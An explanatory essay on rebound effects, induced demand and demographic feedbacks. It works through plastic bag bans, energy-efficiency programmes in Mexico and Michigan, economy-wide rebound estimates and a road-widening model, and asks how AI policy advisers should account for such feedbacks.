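# Should AI policy advisers model rebound effects and induced demand?

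## How a successful policy changes the behaviour it depends on

Public policies often work by making something cheaper, quicker, safer or harder to get. People adjust, and their adjustments can undo part of what the policy achieved or, occasionally, add to it. Energy economists speak of the rebound effect, the part of an expected saving that disappears because efficiency makes use cheaper. Transport planners speak of induced demand, such as the new traffic that appears when a road is widened. Demographers study a related response, the fall in births that tends to follow a fall in child deaths. Governments have begun to put policy questions to AI systems, so whether those systems should forecast such responses, and whether they can, is now a practical question.

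Bans on plastic shopping bags are a small, well-measured example. They spread across 139 Californian cities and counties between 2007 and 2015, and in *Bag leakage*, the economist Rebecca Taylor (2019) used shops' checkout data to see what people bought afterwards. She found that the bans removed 40 million pounds of thin plastic carryout bags a year. But shoppers had been reusing between 12% and 22% of those bags as bin liners, and they bought bin bags to replace them. Sales of small bin bags rose 120%, medium ones 64% and tall kitchen ones 6%, adding about 12 million pounds of plastic. Yu-Kai Huang found the same pattern in a second study, described in the University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*. Sales of 4-gallon and 8-gallon bags jumped while sales of 13-gallon bags barely moved, as one would expect if people were replacing a bag of a particular size.

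### The feedback fraction

The direct effect of a policy is what it would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour in response to its success. For the bag bans that is 40 million pounds. A feedback is a change in behaviour, prices or population that the policy's success causes and that alters the result, here the 12 million pounds of bin bags. The feedback fraction, f, is the share of the direct effect that the feedback cancels: 12 divided by 40, or 0.3. Then

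net effect = direct effect × (1 − f)

and the bans saved 40 × 0.7 = 28 million pounds of plastic. So they worked, about seven-tenths as well as a count of carryout bags would suggest.

When f is 0, the policy has its full direct effect. When f is between 0 and 1, it has only part of that effect. When f is above 1, the feedback outweighs the direct effect and the policy moves its target in the wrong direction, which economists call backfire.

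California's statewide plastic bag ban may also have backfired. The law, passed in 2014, let shops sell thicker plastic bags as "reusable" for a small fee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California plastic bag bill signed into law* (2024), Californians threw away 157,385 tons of plastic bags in 2014 and 231,072 tons in 2021, a rise of 47%, and population growth explains little of it. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the rise the ban caused. Chicago provides better evidence because it first banned thin bags and later replaced the ban with a small tax on every disposable bag. In *Skipping the Bag*, Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found that shops got round the ban by giving away thicker bags, whereas the tax cut bag use sharply. In a later summary, Homonoff and colleagues say only that such a ban "may" increase overall environmental harm. California has since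 ended its exception for thicker bags with a law that took effect on January 1, 2026.

A value of f is specific to a particular policy in a particular place, so advisers cannot simply look it up in a table. In Chicago, the shoppers and the aim stayed the same, but the size of the feedback depended on whether the rule covered close substitutes.

When f is below 0, the feedback adds to the direct effect. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. Recipients spent the money locally, neighbours who received nothing also did better, and prices hardly rose. Each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50. If we count the dollar itself as the direct effect, which is slightly loose, f was about −1.5. An adviser who assumes that feedback always reduces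 a policy's effect will badly underestimate the effect in cases like this.

### Elasticities, and why a good trial can mislead

To forecast f before a policy exists, analysts often start from an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Suppose insulation cuts the fuel a home needs for a given level of warmth by 10%, making warmth 10% cheaper. If the elasticity of demand for warmth with respect to its price is −0.2, the household buys about 2% more warmth, its fuel use falls by roughly 8% instead of 10%, and f is about 0.2. For small changes like this, f is the elasticity with its sign reversed. London Economics' *Comfort Taking* (2024), an evidence review for the UK energy department, covers this method and its weakness: it treats people's sensitivity to price as fixed, when it probably changes over time.

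Scale is a harder problem, because a careful study of a few thousand people can measure a policy's partial effect accurately and still be a poor guide to what happens when a government applies the policy to everybody. The partial effect is the effect on the people treated while the rest of the economy stays as it was. Applying the policy to everybody produces an equilibrium effect, which is what remains once prices, congestion and other people's behaviour have adjusted.

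The standard illustration is college tuition. Economists used to estimate the effect of a subsidy by comparing enrolment among students who faced different fees in different places. Heckman, Lochner and Taber's *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* simulates a national $500 subsidy in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s. With wages held fixed, college attendance rose 5.3%. When wages could move, it rose 0.46%, which puts f at about 0.91. The increase was smaller because more graduates compete for graduate jobs, the wage advantage of a degree shrinks, and young people who see this coming have less reason to enrol. This simulated result depends on the assumption that students have foresight. When the model's students ignored the coming fall in graduate wages, the short-run response was much closer to 5.3%.

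They trace the blind spot to evaluators' methods, which treat a social programme like a drug that affects only the patient who takes it. Some experiments are large enough to capture wider effects. The Kenyan payments came to more than 15% of the local economy, so the researchers could observe how local prices and businesses responded. Most trials are far smaller, so even a tool that summarises them faithfully will mostly report partial effects.

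### A feedback on a different quantity

These fractions are meaningful only when the quantity being measured is specified. Taylor's 0.3 is for pounds of plastic. The same bans also pushed shoppers towards paper, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Banning Plastic Bags Doesn't Work as Intended* puts the increase at more than 80 million pounds of paper bags. Measured by the total weight of bags of all materials, the bans eliminated 40 million pounds and added about 92 million, so f is 2.3 and the bans backfired. For plastic that escapes into rivers and the sea, f is probably below 0.3, since thin carryout bags blow away more easily than full bin bags. All three figures could be correct, and which one matters depends on whether the city was worried about litter or about the energy and water used to make bags.

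Sometimes the feedback affects something the policy was not meant to change, and then a single f is not enough. A vaccination programme is meant to reduce child deaths. If parents whose children survive go on to have fewer births, the programme has still saved as many lives, but the future size of the population has changed. This is a demographic feedback, a change in births or migration that follows a change in survival or living conditions. Subtracting the missing births from the lives saved would make no sense, but someone deciding how many schools to build needs both numbers, and an adviser that reports only the lives saved will give that person a poor forecast.

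### Forecasting a feedback and judging it

Often f is not a measure of waste, because people benefit from the extra use. A family that turns up the thermostat after getting a better boiler is warmer, which is presumably what they wanted. A driver who makes an extra trip on a wider road benefits from the trip, even if it delays other drivers.

The British government has an explicit rule for this. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Valuation of energy use and greenhouse gas (GHG) emissions* (2023), a supplement to the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, gives the example of a group of households that burns 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of gas a year. New boilers would have a direct effect of saving 500 GWh. The households then heat their homes more and use 100 GWh of the saving, so the net saving is 400 GWh and f is 0.2.

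The department counts the 100 GWh of extra heating as a benefit. It values the 400 GWh saved at the cost of supplying gas, which was 4.1p per kilowatt-hour in 2023, giving £16.4 million. It values the extra heating at the retail price, 9.5p, as a measure of what people are willing to pay to be warm. That adds £9.5 million, for a total of £25.9 million. If the households had kept to their old habits, all 500 GWh would have been valued at 4.1p, giving £20.5 million. The rebound therefore increases the policy's estimated benefit before carbon is counted. It reduces the carbon benefit, however, because only the 400 GWh cuts emissions.

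London Economics reach a similar view from evidence on households. They say extra heating can be a "positive and desirable outcome" where people could not keep warm before, and that poorer households tend to show larger rebounds. They conclude that measures to limit the rebound should target only homes that were already comfortable.

Predicting a feedback is therefore a separate task from valuing it. An adviser that leaves out the 100 GWh will overstate the carbon saving. One that includes it but counts it as a loss will predict energy use correctly and still undersell the policy to the people who would benefit most.

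### What governments ask AI systems to do

An AI policy adviser is an AI system that people ask which policy to adopt or what effects a policy will have. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate text, sometimes with tools such as web search.

AI policy advice is appealing partly because policymaking can go so badly without help. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls positions that four men in a Downing Street room put together overnight, and argues that policies nearly always fail because of questions nobody asked. She cites the £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales that began in 2014, which the Ministry of Justice forecast would bring £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose 22%, which outweighed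 the gain. Gilbert does not describe this as a feedback, and her main complaint is that the data came too late for anyone to step in. The case still shows that one measure can improve while the outcome people care about gets worse.

The AI tools that British officials have today mostly find, sort and summarise information. Consult, which helps departments handle responses to public consultations, has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. Policy Atlas, built by the research and innovation foundation Nesta, searches for policy studies from around the world and synthesises their findings. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which about 50 officials, 40 in the health department and the rest in the Cabinet Office, tried the tool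 on live policy questions. Users liked its speed, but one research officer said that weighing the evidence still took as long as ever. Nesta says the tool does not replace an analyst or a full appraisal. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes moving projects beyond the pilot stage as slow and resource-intensive.

An AI tool that only summarises evidence can still miss feedbacks, however. In *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, Policy Atlas explains how the tool grades studies: systematic reviews rank highest, expert opinion ranks lowest, and small samples are penalised. This is a sensible way to rank how firmly a study establishes cause and effect, but it doesn't distinguish partial effects from equilibrium effects. A well-run trial of a tuition subsidy in one town could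 earn a high grade while missing most of what would happen if the subsidy were adopted widely.

Feedbacks are also easy to miss because documents seldom spell them out. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, compared five human experts with three kinds of software on 63 United Nations texts. The experts caught implicit relationships and unstated assumptions in the texts, while the language models missed important context. An example of such an assumption would be that drivers will keep making the same trips. The models dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

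Recommending a policy, unlike summarising evidence, requires a prediction of what the policy will do here, at full scale. That prediction assumes a value of f, even if nobody wrote it down. The line between summarising and recommending is already blurred. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* presents Policy Atlas as a way to pinpoint which ideas could have the greatest impact, and a former adviser to the prime minister told Nesta's researchers that it would be useful to see quickly that an intervention "does work" before writing the prime minister a note. An official can also get a recommendation without any procurement, by asking a general-purpose chatbot which of two schemes to fund.

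### Three answers

One view is that an AI adviser should always model feedbacks, because leaving out f amounts to setting it at zero, and zero needs defending like any other number. A second is that it should model them only where a plausible feedback could change the choice, because modelling takes effort and an adviser that warns about everything will often warn of feedbacks that are absent or too small to matter. A third is that it should leave the forecast to specialist traffic, energy and population models and the analysts who run them, and at most point out that someone should ask about feedbacks. The boiler guidance draws on all three. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero tells analysts to value direct rebound routinely, but lets them skip indirect rebound, where people spend the savings on other things, because the work would be disproportionate in most appraisals. It also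 asks them to consider detailed modelling once a policy is big enough to shift energy demand or prices.

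## Energy efficiency: how much of the saving is lost

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently increases coal consumption. At the time, many people in Britain feared that the country would run out of coal, and some experts hoped that better engines would ease the problem. Jevons observed that James Watt's steam engine did the same work as Thomas Newcomen's earlier one on far less coal, and that coal use soared after Watt introduced it because steam power became cheap enough for many more industries to adopt. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. It is a claim of backfire, a feedback fraction (f) above 1.

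Jevons relied on a before-and-after comparison, though, and Britain was industrialising so fast that coal use would have grown a good deal even without better engines. To show backfire, he needed to know how much coal the country would have burned if it had kept Newcomen's engines. Nobody could observe that, and the argument for backfire has had the same problem ever since.

The argument revived in the 1980s, when the economist Daniel Khazzoom complained that the California Energy Commission was setting efficiency standards for domestic appliances without considering that people might use efficient appliances more. Leonard Brookes, then chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, went further and argued that efficiency gains would raise energy use across the whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this idea the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and showed that it holds in standard models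 of economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. In those models, efficiency makes energy cheaper relative to labour and machinery, so firms use more energy, and it also speeds up economic growth. Saunders added that this didn't prove the postulate. Steve Sorrell reviewed the case for backfire in 2009 and found that it still rested mostly on anecdote, rhetoric and simple models, though he thought economy-wide rebound was probably larger than most people assumed.

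### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

A driver who buys a more efficient car pays less for each mile and so drives more. This extra use of a service that has become cheaper is called direct rebound. The driver probably still saves some money and spends it on something else, perhaps a flight or a sofa, that takes energy to make or run. This is indirect rebound. If many drivers switch to efficient cars, demand for petrol falls, which lowers its price, and other people burn more of it, including people whose cars are no more efficient than before. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, call responses of this kind macroeconomic rebound, and call the total of all three kinds "economy-wide rebound".

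The size of indirect rebound depends on what people buy with the money they save. Suppose a household saves $100 on gas and spends it on goods that take a tenth as much energy per dollar as gas. The new spending uses up a tenth of the energy saved, which adds 0.1 to f. If the household borrowed to buy its new boiler, the repayments take up part of the $100 and leave less to spend.

When efficiency lowers energy prices, people buy more energy, which offsets part of the saving. Suppose efficient cars reduce the amount of petrol people want at today's price by 1%, and each 1% fall in the price leads drivers to buy 0.2% more and oil companies to produce 0.6% less. The price has to fall by 1.25% before supply matches demand. Production is then down by only 0.75%, so a quarter of the saving is lost. In general, the part of f due to falling prices is the elasticity of demand divided by the sum of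 the elasticities of demand and supply, ignoring signs. In this example, it is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

That fraction doesn't depend on the size of the programme. Replacing 1,000 cars lowers the price of petrol by too little to detect, but every driver in the market pays the lower price, and the extra petrol they buy in total still offsets a quarter of the saving. A trial that compares participants with non-participants can't measure this effect, because both groups pay the same lower price.

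Efficiency also makes firms more productive, which raises incomes and spending, and it makes energy-intensive goods cheaper relative to other goods. Other responses reduce rebound. Lower energy prices cut energy companies' profits, so they may invest less in new supply, and prices then recover. Brockway and colleagues therefore say that rebound can be larger or smaller in the long run than in the short run.

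### Direct rebound as an elasticity

The insulation example earlier used a shortcut, that f is the elasticity with its sign reversed. A little algebra shows where it comes from. Let e be the energy needed for one unit of a service, such as a mile of driving or an hour of cooling, and let S be the number of units people use. Total energy use is e × S. If energy is the only running cost and its price stays the same, a 1% fall in e makes the service 1% cheaper. Call the elasticity of demand for the service with respect to its cost η (the Greek letter eta), which is normally negative. People then use −η% more of the service. Energy use falls by 1% because of the technology and rises by −η% because of the extra use, so

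% change in energy use = % change in e × (1 + η)

The direct effect was the full 1%, so the share lost, f, is −η.

For larger improvements, adding the percentages is no longer accurate. If e falls by a share s and the elasticity stays constant, energy use ends up at (1 − s)^(1 + η) times its old level. With a 20% fall in energy per unit and an elasticity of −0.2, use of the service rises by about 4.6%, since 0.8^(−0.2) is 1.046. Energy use is then 0.8 × 1.046, or about 83.7% of what it was. The household saves 16.3% instead of 20%, so f is about 0.18, slightly below the 0.2 that the shortcut gives.

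The rebound is smaller if energy is only part of the cost. Suppose energy makes up half the cost of the service and the rest is maintenance and wear. The same 20% improvement then makes the service only 10% cheaper, use rises by about 2.1%, and f falls to about 0.09. An analyst who puts an elasticity into the formula without checking what else people pay for will tend to overstate the rebound.

Backfire through this route alone requires an elasticity beyond −1, meaning that a 1% cut in cost raises use by more than 1%. Demand for steam power may have been that elastic in Jevons's time, when whole industries would adopt it once they could afford it. By contrast, American farmers became far more productive during the twentieth century, but people did not eat proportionately more, and farming's share of employment fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2%.

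### Mexico's refrigerators and air conditioners

From 2009 to 2012, a Mexican government programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones, providing a large, unintended test of these ideas. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) evaluated the programme. Each household had to hand over an appliance at least ten years old and buy a new one of the same type. It received up to about $140 in cash and, if it wanted one, a cheap loan. Recycling centres destroyed the old appliances so that nobody could resell them.

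The forecasts were very optimistic. *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, compares its results with a World Bank forecast that each new refrigerator would save 481 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year and each new air conditioner 1,200 kWh. These engineering calculations did not account for changes in how people used the appliances. The World Bank and the consultancy McKinsey both concluded that the replacements would pay for themselves even without counting the climate benefits.

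Davis and colleagues obtained electricity bills for more than 25 million households, nearly every residential customer in the country. They compared each participant's use before and after the replacement with that of similar households that had not taken part, in some cases next-door neighbours. Among refrigerator buyers, electricity use was almost flat in the months before the new machine arrived and then dropped by about 10 kWh a month. When they assigned the same dates to the comparison households, they saw no drop, so the weather or the recession is unlikely to explain the change.

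Replacing a refrigerator saved 134 kWh a year, a little over a quarter of the forecast. Households with new air conditioners used 92 kWh a year more than before. Across the roughly 950,000 replacements in the draft, the programme saved about 100 gigawatt-hours a year, while the World Bank's figures implied more than 500. The programme spent about $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided.

The air conditioners may have backfired, but the refrigerators almost certainly did not have an f of 0.72. Most people leave a refrigerator running all the time, so a lower running cost gives them little reason to use it more. Davis and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the gap. Some households bought larger models, and each extra cubic foot adds about 10 kWh a year. Ice and water dispensers in the door add about 80 kWh. Two extra cubic feet and a dispenser would therefore account for around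 100 of a household's missing 347 kWh. Some of the old refrigerators probably didn't work at all, despite the rules, and replacing one of those adds the new refrigerator's whole consumption. The old refrigerators were also only 13 years old on average, partly because the biggest subsidies went to households that used little electricity, which tended to exclude those with the worst machines.

The forecast was also uncertain. Another engineering study had predicted that replacing old Mexican refrigerators would save 315 kWh. The shortfall is 57% against that forecast instead of 72%, even though people's behavior is the same in both calculations. Any error in an engineering forecast therefore carries over into an estimate of f that uses the forecast as its direct effect.

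Extra use explains the air conditioner results much better. People can turn them on for more hours or set them colder, and many Mexican households had been rationing their cooling. The timing also fits, since electricity use hardly changed in winter and rose by about 15 kWh a month in summer, with the biggest increase in bills covering August and September. In May and June the new machines reduced consumption, as one would expect if people used only slightly more cooling in those months.

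But even here the rise is not purely rebound. New air conditioners were quieter and came with thermostats and remote controls, so people would probably have run them more even if an hour of cooling had cost the same. Economists call the response to a lower running cost a movement along the demand curve, and the response to a better machine a shift of the curve. Billing data show only the combined effect. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting electricity demand, since power stations have to supply the electricity either way, but it matters a great deal for estimating an elasticity from Mexico and applying it somewhere else.

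The estimated increases were, if anything, larger in richer counties, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The usual theory instead predicts the largest rebound among poor households, because they have the most unmet need for cooling.

An adviser shouldn't treat Mexico as a general rule, because results elsewhere differ. Novan and Smith (2016), in *The Incentive to Overinvest in Energy Efficiency*, used hourly meter readings and found that the average household that upgraded its air conditioner cut its electricity use by 5%. Chuang, Delmas and Pincetl (2022), in *Are Residential Energy Efficiency Upgrades Effective?*, studied the bills of more than 11 million households in Southern California and found that efficiency upgrades reduced electricity use by 4% overall, though the effect varied widely by type of upgrade. Whether the same kind of machine saves electricity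 or uses more can therefore depend on how much cooling people were going without.

### A shortfall with almost no rebound

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) found a shortfall in Michigan about as large as that of the Mexican refrigerators, and the researchers visited homes to see whether rebound explained it. They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home efficiency programme in the United States, which gives low-income households free insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing. The average home in the study received work worth about $5,150. An auditor first entered details of each house into a computer model, and the programme paid only for measures whose predicted savings exceeded their cost.

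Fowlie and colleagues couldn't refuse eligible households a place in a federal programme, so they randomised encouragement instead. They chose a quarter of about 30,000 households at random and offered them help with applying, including thousands of home visits and phone calls. Although the improvements were free, only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherised, compared with less than 1% of the others. The researchers then compared the energy use of all the households in each group and divided the difference by the gap in participation to estimate the effect on homes that took part because of the encouragement.

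Those homes used about 20% less energy, a saving of 17 million British thermal units (BTU) a year. (A million BTU is about 293 kWh.) The model had projected 56 million, so the households received only about 30% of the projected saving. The work cost roughly twice as much as the energy it saved.

Fowlie and colleagues found no clear evidence that families had turned up the heating, though someone who saw only these figures might report an f of 0.7 and conclude that they had. The researchers sent surveyors to weatherized and unweatherized homes on cold days in March and April 2013 to record thermostat settings (in 899 homes) and measure the air temperature (in 688). Weatherized homes were about 0.65°F warmer, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero and vanished when the researchers removed extreme readings. Thermostats in weatherized homes were set about 0.6°F lower,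 perhaps because a less draughty house feels comfortable at a lower setting.

Even if the 0.65°F of extra warmth was real, it explains only about 2% of the gap between predicted and actual savings. According to Fowlie and colleagues, keeping a weatherized home one degree warmer cost about $1.67 a month in winter. Over six winter months, 0.65°F comes to $6.50, or about 0.8 million BTU at the gas prices of the time. The model had overstated the saving by 39 million BTU. The homes would have had to be about 30°F warmer to explain the whole gap.

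The temperature survey has limits. A surveyor in one room can't tell whether the family has started heating others, and only some households answered the door. The homes surveyed also came from a wider group of applicants, not just from the randomised experiment. But hidden rebound would have to be enormous to explain a gap of this size. Fowlie and colleagues think the most likely cause is the audit model, which overestimated how much gas the homes used before the work by more than 25% and so predicted savings that were too large.

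This also matters for older research on rebound. Fowlie and colleagues point to a 1986 study by Dubin, Miedema and Chandran, who assumed that the engineering estimates were right and inferred people's responses from them, so any error in those estimates would look like rebound. An AI adviser that confused the two would recommend the wrong remedy. If rebound had caused the Michigan shortfall, the government could have raised fuel prices or accepted the extra warmth as a benefit. If the audit model caused it, the government needs a better model and should probably stop paying for some of the measures.

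### How large is economy-wide rebound?

Researchers disagree about how much of an energy saving is lost across the whole economy, and household studies can't settle the question. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013), in *The rebound effect is overplayed*, called rebound "a distraction" in energy policy. They estimated that behavioural responses cancel 5–30% of the intended saving, and that the total loss is no more than 60% once macroeconomic effects are included. On those figures, an efficiency policy always saves some energy, and usually most of the intended amount.

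Some later estimates of household rebound are higher. One statistical analysis of 1,118 estimates from 43 studies puts the average, with direct and indirect rebound combined, at about 41–52%.

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the economy-wide total and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected saving. They divided the studies by method:

| Method | How it works | Studies | Average rebound |
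|---|---|---|---|
| Computable general equilibrium models | Simulate firms, households and markets with and without an efficiency gain | 21 | 58% |
| Other macroeconomic models | Compare simulated energy use with and without efficiency gains, using other kinds of economic model | 4 | 62% |
| Econometric analysis | Estimates the response from historical data | 4 | 104% |
| Growth accounting | Compares energy saved with energy that new growth required | 4 | 46% |

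The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since an average of 58% is just inside the 60% ceiling that Gillingham and colleagues gave. They disagree partly about what to conclude from a number near the top of that range. Someone deciding whether to subsidise insulation can reasonably say that a policy that loses 58% of its expected saving still saves energy. Brockway and colleagues were worried about forecasts of global energy use, where losing half the saving is a serious problem. In most of the scenarios they examined, energy use per unit of economic output falls by more than 2.4% a year during the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971. They found that the models behind these scenarios leave out many of the ways rebound occurs.

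Researchers disagree most about estimates of rebound near or above 100%. One of the most prominent comes from Bruns, Moneta and Stern, who, according to Brockway and colleagues, used US data from 1973 to 2016 to build a statistical model in which energy use, economic output and energy prices each depend on recent values of all three. They treated changes in energy use that output and prices did not explain as changes in efficiency, then tracked energy use afterwards. After four years, rebound had reached about 100%, so the saving was gone. This approach needs few assumptions about how the economy works, but it may mistake other changes for efficiency gains. If some of the unexplained drops in energy use were temporary and had other causes, energy use would recover on its own, which would look exactly like complete rebound.

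### Why the methods disagree

Researchers don't agree on what an efficiency improvement is. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, distinguish between an efficiency gain that costs nothing and a particular policy, such as a standard or a subsidy. A free gain makes people richer, so they use more energy, whereas a policy usually costs money, which leaves less to spend on other things. Nearly all the general equilibrium studies in Brockway and colleagues' review simulate free gains, and only one includes the cost of the equipment in its main estimate. Their results therefore probably overstate the rebound from a typical government programme.

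But free gains can't be the whole explanation. Barker and colleagues modelled the efficiency policies that the International Energy Agency listed in 2006, including the investment those policies required, and still estimated a rebound of about 50% by 2030, mostly because of higher economic output. Brockway and colleagues consider this study especially relevant to policy. Modelling gains as free can also understate rebound, because real technologies often save labour or materials along with energy, which raises output more than the models allow for.

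General equilibrium models also depend heavily on elasticities that nobody knows well, especially how easily firms can replace labour and machinery with energy. In one British study, rebound for electricity was 21% when the number of people willing to work was fixed and 47% when higher wages could draw more people into work. One research team simulated a 5% efficiency gain in all UK industries and found rebound of about 30%, while another simulated the same gain in Scotland and found rebound of more than 130%. Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when its generators become more efficient they can sell much more there. An analyst who looks only at Scotland will see backfire, even if some of the extra Scottish output replaces electricity that English power stations would have generated.

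Growth accounting has a different problem. Suppose a country's output rises by 3% in a year, energy use per unit of output falls by 2%, and technical progress explains half of the growth. The efficiency gain saves about 2% of the country's energy, and the growth due to technical progress uses about 1.5% more, so the method gives a rebound of roughly 70%. Brockway and colleagues think such estimates are too low because the method ignores every cause of rebound except growth, and because national averages hide improvements in individual industries. However, the method also attributes to energy efficiency some growth that may have come from better software or management, which pushes the estimate up. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

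An earlier study by Brockway and other colleagues shows most clearly how much the estimate depends on the method. It applied two methods to the same three countries from 1980 to 2010. An econometric estimate of how energy use responds to efficiency gave a rebound of 13% for the United States, 13% for the United Kingdom and 208% for China. Growth accounting gave 40%, 54% and 77% respectively. Another econometric study produced figures for individual countries ranging from −2,716% to 636%, which Brockway and colleagues call implausible.

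Averages across studies like these deserve only modest trust. Many of the models share assumptions about production and technology, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, and a few extreme estimates can shift an average a lot. Still, the evidence makes around half of the expected saving a better default for the economy-wide rebound than zero. Backfire is possible in particular industries and places, especially where exports can expand easily, but nobody has shown that it is the normal result of efficiency policy.

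The right figure for an AI adviser to use depends on the question. If a city asks how much electricity a refrigerator subsidy will save its residents, direct rebound is probably close to zero, and the adviser should focus more on the engineering forecast and the condition of the old refrigerators. If a finance ministry asks how much ten years of efficiency standards will reduce national energy demand, the adviser should test values of f from perhaps 0.3 to 1 and say whether the plan still works at the high end.

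### AI's own energy use

People now make the same argument about AI. In a paper at the 2025 FAccT conference, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that more efficient AI won't necessarily do less environmental harm, because efficiency can encourage more use and the result also depends on business incentives, regulation and social norms. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has also invoked the Jevons paradox when talking about AI. If engineers halve the energy needed for each answer, total energy use rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. Electricity is only part of the cost of an answer, which should limit the rebound. But improvements that save electricity often save time on expensive chips too, so prices can fall much further than they would from the electricity savings alone. AI systems are also becoming more capable, and people use a better product more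 even at the same price, just as Mexican families may have run a quieter air conditioner for longer. Growth in data centres' electricity use therefore doesn't prove backfire. To show that, one would need to know how much electricity they would have used if each answer still took as much energy as before, a comparison Jevons lacked for coal.

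## Road widening: how new lanes create traffic

Most roads are free to use, so travel time is the main deterrent to driving. Widening a busy road makes trips faster, and people drive more, much as Mexican households ran their new air conditioners more. Transport researchers call the extra vehicle travel that results from a road improvement "induced traffic".

People noticed the effect long ago. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a paper for the British transport department, quotes an official 1938 survey on the Great West Road. When the road opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route had, and traffic on the old route didn't fall. In 1962 the economist Anthony Downs proposed a general law that rush-hour congestion on a highway rises to meet its capacity.

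### Where the new traffic comes from

Suppose a city widens the motorway between its western suburbs and its centre. Within days or weeks, drivers who had used back streets to avoid the jams move onto the motorway, and people who had left home at 6 a.m. to beat the traffic start leaving at 7:30. Over the following months, some bus and train passengers switch to driving, some shoppers choose a bigger store further away, and people make trips they used to skip. Over several years, families buy houses further out because the commute has become bearable, developers build more houses there, and firms put warehouses near the junctions.

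Which of these responses matter depends on what is being forecast. Drivers who change their route or departure time add few miles to the region's total, but they can fill the motorway again at 8 a.m. A forecast of rush-hour travel times therefore has to include them, while a forecast of carbon emissions can mostly leave them out and should focus on new trips, longer trips and houses built further away.

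Duranton and Turner (2011) give some idea of how slow the slowest responses are in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, citing their earlier estimate that 10% more road raises a metropolitan area's population by 1.3% after ten years and 2% after twenty. Goodwin says even the best official models provide little information about how long each response takes.

### A worked example

Consider a single road from a suburb to a city centre. The trip takes 10 minutes when the road is empty, and traffic makes it longer. If q people drive in the morning peak and the road has capacity c, the travel time in minutes is

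t = 10 + 10q/c

The number of people who drive also depends on how long the trip takes:

q = 6000 − 200t

so each extra minute puts off 200 drivers. With a capacity of 2,000, both equations hold only when 2,000 people drive and the trip takes 20 minutes. The city then raises the capacity to 3,000.

| | Trips | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 2,000 | 20 |
| After widening, if demand stayed fixed | 2,000 | 16.7 |
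| After widening, once drivers respond | 2,400 | 18 |

The direct effect is a saving of 3.3 minutes. Drivers actually save 2 minutes, so the feedback fraction, f, is 0.4.

Following the adjustment in rounds shows why the time settles at 18 minutes. At 16.7 minutes, 2,667 people want to drive, which raises the time to 18.9 minutes. At 18.9 minutes, only 2,222 want to drive, and the time falls to 17.4. Each swing is a third smaller than the one before.

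This is a one-road version of a standard model that Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, call traffic assignment with elastic demand. The basic assignment model takes a fixed number of travellers between each pair of places and calculates which routes they take. The elastic version replaces each fixed number with a demand function, which gives the number of travellers for any travel time on the quickest route. Boyles and colleagues show that the elastic model has exactly one equilibrium if travel times rise continuously with traffic and demand falls continuously as travel times rise.

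Gartner's transformation lets software designed for fixed demand solve problems with elastic demand. The modeller adds an imaginary road for people who stay at home and makes it slower the more people use it. In the example, 6,000 people would travel if the trip took no time. The imaginary road carries 4,000 of them before the widening and 3,600 afterwards. Elastic demand makes the model harder to calibrate, because somebody has to estimate all the demand functions.

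The textbook's measure of benefit is consumer surplus. Each driver has a longest travel time they would accept, and they gain the difference between that and the time the trip actually takes. For the single road,

consumer surplus = ∫₀^q (30 − x/200) dx − qt

where 30 − x/200 is the longest time that driver number x would accept. The total is 10,000 trip-minutes before the widening and 14,400 afterwards, a gain of 4,400. The 2,000 existing drivers save 2 minutes each, which accounts for 4,000. The 400 new drivers gain 1 minute each on average, because some would have driven at just under 20 minutes and others only just find 18 worthwhile. A forecast with fixed demand would put the benefit at 2,000 × 3.33, or 6,667 trip-minutes, about half as much again as the true figure.

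A little algebra shows what determines f on a road like this. Let a be the percentage by which traffic rises when trips become 1% quicker, and b the percentage by which trips lengthen when traffic per unit of capacity rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% widening ends up making trips x% quicker. Traffic then rises by ax%, so traffic per unit of capacity falls by only (1 − ax)%, and x = b(1 − ax). Solving gives x = b/(1 + ab). Without any response, trips would have become b% quicker, so

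f = ab/(1 + ab)

In the example, a is 2 and b is 0.5 before the widening, so f is 0.5. The exact value is 0.4, because the formula is for small changes and the city added 50% to the capacity.

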